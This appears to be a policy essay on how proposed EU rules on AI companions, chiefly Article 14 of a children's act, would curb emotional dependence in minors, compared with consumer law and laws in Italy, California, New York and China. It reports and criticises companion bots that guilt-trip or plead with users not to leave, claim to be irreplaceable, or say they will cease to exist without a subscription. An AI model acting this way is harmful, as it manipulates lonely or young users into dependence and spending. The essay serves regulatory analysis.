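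Article 14's clearest rule, on memory, has the weakest evidence behind it. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, memory had almost no effect on how attached people became, while warmth had a clear effect. The article covers warmth only through its much vaguer rule on simulated relationships. Memory may matter more to a child over a year than it did to adults over four weeks. But if the memory rule is the only one that authorities can easily enforce, it might do little to reduce dependence.

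### When forgetting is dangerous

A recital explaining the proposal's memory rule says that persistent memory lets a system collect sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns over time. When a companion remembers Mia's loneliness, she doesn't have to explain it again, and the companion seems to know her. But memory also makes it easier for the companion to keep bringing up her loneliness, even on a good day when she is thinking about something else.

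Suppose she says on Monday that she wants to die, and on Tuesday that she is giving away her favourite things. The safety exception exists for cases like this. A companion that remembers Monday's conversation should recognise a warning sign, but one that doesn't might praise her generosity.

To use the exception, a company has to decide what to keep before it knows what will matter. It could store a short note that Mia had mentioned suicide and use it only to check later conversations for danger, so the companion couldn't bring up her lunch or her favourite song. That would separate the two uses of memory fairly well, but they would still overlap if the companion said, "I'm worried about you after what you told me yesterday." This might be the right thing to say, but it might also convince her more than anything else that week that the companion cares.

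The exception could also become too broad. Loneliness can be a risk to a child's health, so a company might argue that it needs to remember every time a child mentions feeling lonely, for safety. Another company, afraid of fines, might delete everything. The law or its guidance should therefore specify which disclosures a chatbot may remember, for how long, and how it may use them.

### When does attachment become dependence?

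Article 14 asks companies to predict whether a design is "likely to create emotional dependencies", but the threshold for "likely" is unclear. Suppose an AI companion has 500,000 users under 18 and 2% of them become dependent. Any one child is unlikely to become dependent, but the product has still created 10,000 dependencies. The company complies if "likely" refers to the individual child. If it refers to all the users together, almost any popular companion would break the rule, however carefully it was designed.

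A better question is how many more children become dependent because of a particular feature. Suppose 2% become dependent when the companion says it missed them, and 1.5% when it doesn't. Among 500,000 children, the feature would make 2,500 more dependent. But a trial would need nearly 11,000 children in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Even the large French trial was much smaller, and all its participants were adults. Few parents or ethics committees would agree to a trial that gives children a companion to see whether they become dependent on it.

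Roeingh also notes that the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently, and that a chatbot can feel like a friend without ever claiming to be one. An authority also could not treat every sign of overreliance as dependence, because Nguyen and colleagues found such signs in many conversations without evidence of harm.

Regulators could avoid much of this difficulty by listing specific behaviours. Roeingh's examples of where the trouble begins are a bot that acts upset when a child leaves, one that presents itself as irreplaceable, and one that pulls the child away from other people. A company could test for these before release by having another model play a lonely child and say goodbye hundreds of times, much as De Freitas and colleagues did in their audit. The test would measure the companion's behaviour without requiring a prediction about any child.

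The general rule is still useful because a list of prohibited behaviours would not cover a companion that is simply very warm, and companies might find new behaviours that have the same effect. But the rule would be much easier for companies to obey and for regulators to enforce if the law or official guidance also named the behaviours that are clearly prohibited.

### Training and parents

Roeingh also criticizes Article 14 for not expressly addressing how companies train their models. Even if nobody told Mia's companion to say it missed her, the model could have learned to say such things because people rated warm replies highly.

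This gap may be smaller than it looks, because the article covers "system behaviours" and so would apply to the message whether it came from a written instruction or from training. The difficulty is greater when one company trains the model and another uses it to build a companion. The second company can write instructions, filter replies or choose a different model, but it can't change the training. Rules for the companion might therefore leave the company that trained the model with little reason to correct the behaviour.

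The proposal also leaves a lot to parents. In *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*, Galissaire (2026) describes a survey of 970 French people aged 11 to 17 and 1,138 parents of children that age, which YouGov carried out in June for the think tank interface. Among 11- and 12-year-olds, 40% said they used general-purpose AI at least weekly, while parents' estimates put the figure at 26%. Only 32% of parents felt they had enough support to help their children with AI, and 42% said they got none. Mia's parents could turn on every available control and still not know that she talks to the companion about lunch.

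Galissaire also asks why children under 13 generally couldn't have a social media account but could use an AI companion with their parents' permission. The two products carry different risks, so different rules may be right, but she wants evidence to justify the difference. In 2025, Parliament asked for the same age limit for both, so negotiators could well disagree about companions. An age limit would be simpler than asking parents to supervise, but it could cut off children who have nobody else to talk to, or push them to an app that doesn't check ages.

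### The case for acting now

Researchers have tested companions mostly on adults. In the French survey, half of the teenagers who regularly used AI companions had negative emotions at least weekly, compared with 38% of all those surveyed, but Galissaire cautions that unhappy teenagers may be more likely to seek out a companion. Among users of companions, 59% said they spent more time on them than they would like, compared with 45% for general-purpose AI. This is a reason to examine how companies design companions, though wanting to spend less time on something isn't the same as being dependent on it.

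Part of the case for acting anyway is that Mia would lose little. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, warmth increased attachment but not well-being. If children respond the same way, a companion that listened to Mia but never said it missed her would be about as good for her. The well-being app Flourish shows that companies can do without such messages.

Waiting also carries risks. In the French survey, 16% of 11- and 12-year-olds regularly used AI companions, and 14% of those who used generative AI confided in it. A five-year study of Mia's class would not produce results until she was 17, by which time the products would have changed completely. The duty to monitor could supply some of the missing evidence sooner if companies had to let independent researchers examine the results.

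These arguments support a ban on pleading and guilt-tripping much better than they support a general limit on memory. Memory is clearly useful, including for homework, and there is little evidence against it. Lawmakers could keep the limit for companions and study its effects before applying it to every assistant a child might use.

They should also plan for children who are already attached when the rules take effect. Replika's users grieved when its maker changed their companions overnight. If Mia's companion suddenly forgot her and turned formal, she might think it had stopped liking her. A few weeks' notice, with an explanation she could understand, would reduce the shock.

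### What protection would adults get?

Once Mia turns 18 and proves her age, Article 14 will no longer protect her. She would have to rely mainly on the AI Act's bans and on consumer law. The Digital Fairness Act would update consumer law by replacing a 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a single regulation. Each of the 27 member states has turned the directive into its own national law, but the regulation would apply directly in all of them.

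The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) says the new law would keep the directive's bans on misleading and aggressive practices. It would add rules on addictive design, unfair personalisation, practices that maximise spending, and dark patterns, which are designs that push or trick people into choices. It would also cover influencer marketing, pricing and contracts. The Commission mentions risks to consumers' finances and to their mental and physical well-being, and says vulnerable people suffer most.

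The new rules would apply only to commercial practices, meaning roughly what a business does to promote, sell or supply something to consumers. Having an AI companion plead with a paying subscriber not to cancel is clearly such a practice. The 2005 directive already forbids traders from explicitly telling customers that the trader's job or livelihood is at risk if they don't buy. A companion that says it will cease to exist without the user's subscription makes much the same appeal.

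The law less obviously covers free companions, because a user who stays for another minute hasn't bought anything. But in guidance on the old directive, the Commission already treats continuing to use an online service as a decision that unfair practices can distort. On that view, the law could cover the messages that kept people chatting after they said goodbye in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment.

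It would be much harder to apply to the man in his sixties who enjoys talking to an assistant every night. If the company hasn't misled or pressured him, consumer law provides little basis for action, even if the habit is making him lonelier. The rules on addictive design might help if the company had built the product to prolong his visits, but they would be less useful if he came back only because the assistant was kind. An adult has a strong claim to make that choice for himself, so it may be right for the law not to intervene in that case.

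The existing rules also bear on AI agents that shop for consumers. The old directive bans companies from showing search results without clearly disclosing any payment for a higher ranking. The memorandum says the new law would keep such prohibitions. If an agent showed the man three washing machines and ranked them by commission, its maker would probably have to say so. The rule fits less well when the agent buys one machine without showing him any results. Disclosure is also a weaker protection than the loyalty that Warner's US bill would require.

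### Italy, California, New York and China

In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the maker of Replika, €5 million. It found that the company had lacked a proper legal basis for using people's data, had informed them poorly and had no effective age check when the authority intervened in 2023. The authority didn't have to show that Replika had made anyone emotionally dependent, and these breaches are easier to prove than a child's dependence. But a companion app could comply with all these rules and still encourage dependence, for example by telling a child each evening that it had missed her.

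California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates AI companions directly. Companies must have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the companion is an AI and remind the user to take a break at least every three hours. Mia talks to her companion for twenty minutes a night, so she might never see that reminder. According to Rogers (2026), child-safety groups complained that lawmakers had weakened the bill under industry pressure. The groups preferred AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering minors a companion that could foreseeably harm them in certain ways, but Governor Gavin Newsom didn't sign it.

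New York has come closer to Article 14 with a law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, 2026. It restricts twelve kinds of companion features for users under 18, including simulated emotions, flattery and the use of something a child confided earlier (Brinsa, 2026, *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*). The law can also cover general-purpose assistants, and it treats users as children until they prove otherwise. Naming features avoids some of the uncertainty about what is "likely" to cause dependence, but the list includes personal opinions, so the law may also restrict some harmless conversations.

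China's approach gives adults more protection than the KIDS Act would. In December 2025, its internet regulator published for comment rules on human-like AI that would forbid companies from designing it to replace social contact or induce dependence. A companion would have to let users leave when they ask, and remind them to pause after two hours of continuous use. Companies would also have to assess users' emotions and dependence, and step in when someone seems addicted or in extreme distress. Such monitoring deals with harm that builds up over months better than a check before release can, but it requires companies to analyse every user's private conversations.
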